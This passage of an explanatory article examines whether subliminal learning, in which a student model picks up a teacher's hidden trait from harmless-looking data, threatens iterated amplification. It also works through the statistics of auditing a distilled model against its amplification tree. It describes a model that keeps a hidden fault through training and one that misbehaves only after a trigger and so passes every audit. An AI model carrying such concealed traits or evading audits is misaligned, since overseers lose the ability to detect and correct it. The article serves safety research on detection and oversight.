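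Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method for finding the hidden trait. It searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the training data. In 18 of 20 runs, it found a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. One such prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Of the eight earlier methods they compared, only LARGO ever named the animal, in seven runs. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of prompting it.

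### Does this apply to iterated amplification?

In iterated amplification, a model learns from answers that copies of itself helped to produce, so teacher and student have the same origin. The group of copies also resembles a prompted teacher in that it combines the model's existing weights with extra information. But if the copies already have a trait, so does the model learning from them. Subliminal learning might then help preserve the trait through training meant to remove it, without having to introduce it.

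The match is closer if developers start each round with a fresh copy of the original model, hoping to leave behind faults from earlier rounds. Even if they check every answer from the old model before training on it, the experiments suggest that faults could return through answers that contain nothing wrong. A fault could also come from the imitator of the human expert, if developers built it from the same original model.

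Other differences make the risk harder to judge. In the subliminal learning experiments, one teacher with a constant trait usually produced all the training data. A fault in one copy in a thousand would leave a much weaker signal. In the 2018 system, the imitator was a separate network that chose the final answer, often a single symbol, which may have limited what could pass through. But short answers are not a reliable defence, given the results with single digits. Developers could start the student from an unrelated model, but Hu and colleagues cite recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects, as they would need to in iterated amplification.

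None of these experiments trained a model on answers from a composite of its own copies, or repeated the process over several rounds. They show that checking the content of training answers does not guarantee that a student learns only that content. It is still unknown how much this would affect iterated amplification. A developer could run a method like SALVE on the composite's answers, but each answer depends on different subanswers, so there may be no single prompt to recover.

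### Auditing the model against the tree

A developer who keeps the tree can still use it to check the distilled model. After the model has answered its users' questions, the developer picks some at random, runs the full tree on each, and compares the answers. The model cannot behave differently for the audit, because the developer chooses which questions to check only after the model has answered them.

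If the model and the tree disagree on a share $p$ of questions, the chance of finding no disagreement in 3,000 audits is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If the audits find no disagreements, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A single disagreement would raise that limit to about 0.16 per cent. The 3,000 audits would take 364 calls each, or about 1.1 million in total. If the model answers ten million questions, the audits add about 11 per cent to the number of calls. Running the tree for every question would take 3.64 billion calls.

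A rate of 0.1 per cent would still allow 10,000 disagreements among those ten million answers. If the model failed on one question in 100,000, there would be about 100 failures, but the audit would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need to audit about three million answers, using about 1.1 billion calls.

The limit applies only to the kinds of question the developer sampled. An attacker who has found a bad input can send it repeatedly, and a model that misbehaves only after a particular event could pass every audit until then. The developer can audit questions about large payments or medical treatment separately, but each group needs its own 3,000 audits to get the same limit.

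An audit also measures agreement, and the tree may be wrong. On any set of questions,

$$P(\text{model wrong}) \le P(\text{tree wrong}) + P(\text{model and tree disagree}).$$

If the tree is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and an audit shows that the model disagrees with it at most 0.1 per cent of the time, we know only that the model is wrong at most 5.1 per cent of the time. If the tree's answer leaves out the ferry fares because nobody asked about them, and the model's answer leaves them out too, the audit won't detect the error.

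The audit is more informative if the lower levels of the tree do not depend on the model under test. Running only the top level and letting copies of the distilled model answer the three subquestions would save money, because each audit would take four calls instead of 364. But the copies could repeat the model's mistakes and confirm its wrong answer.

When the model and the tree give different answers, the developer can search the tree's record for a faulty step. If the tree is right, its record shows how to reach the correct answer but not why the model went wrong. The developer can add the question to the training data, but needs a new random sample to find out whether the model has also improved on other questions.
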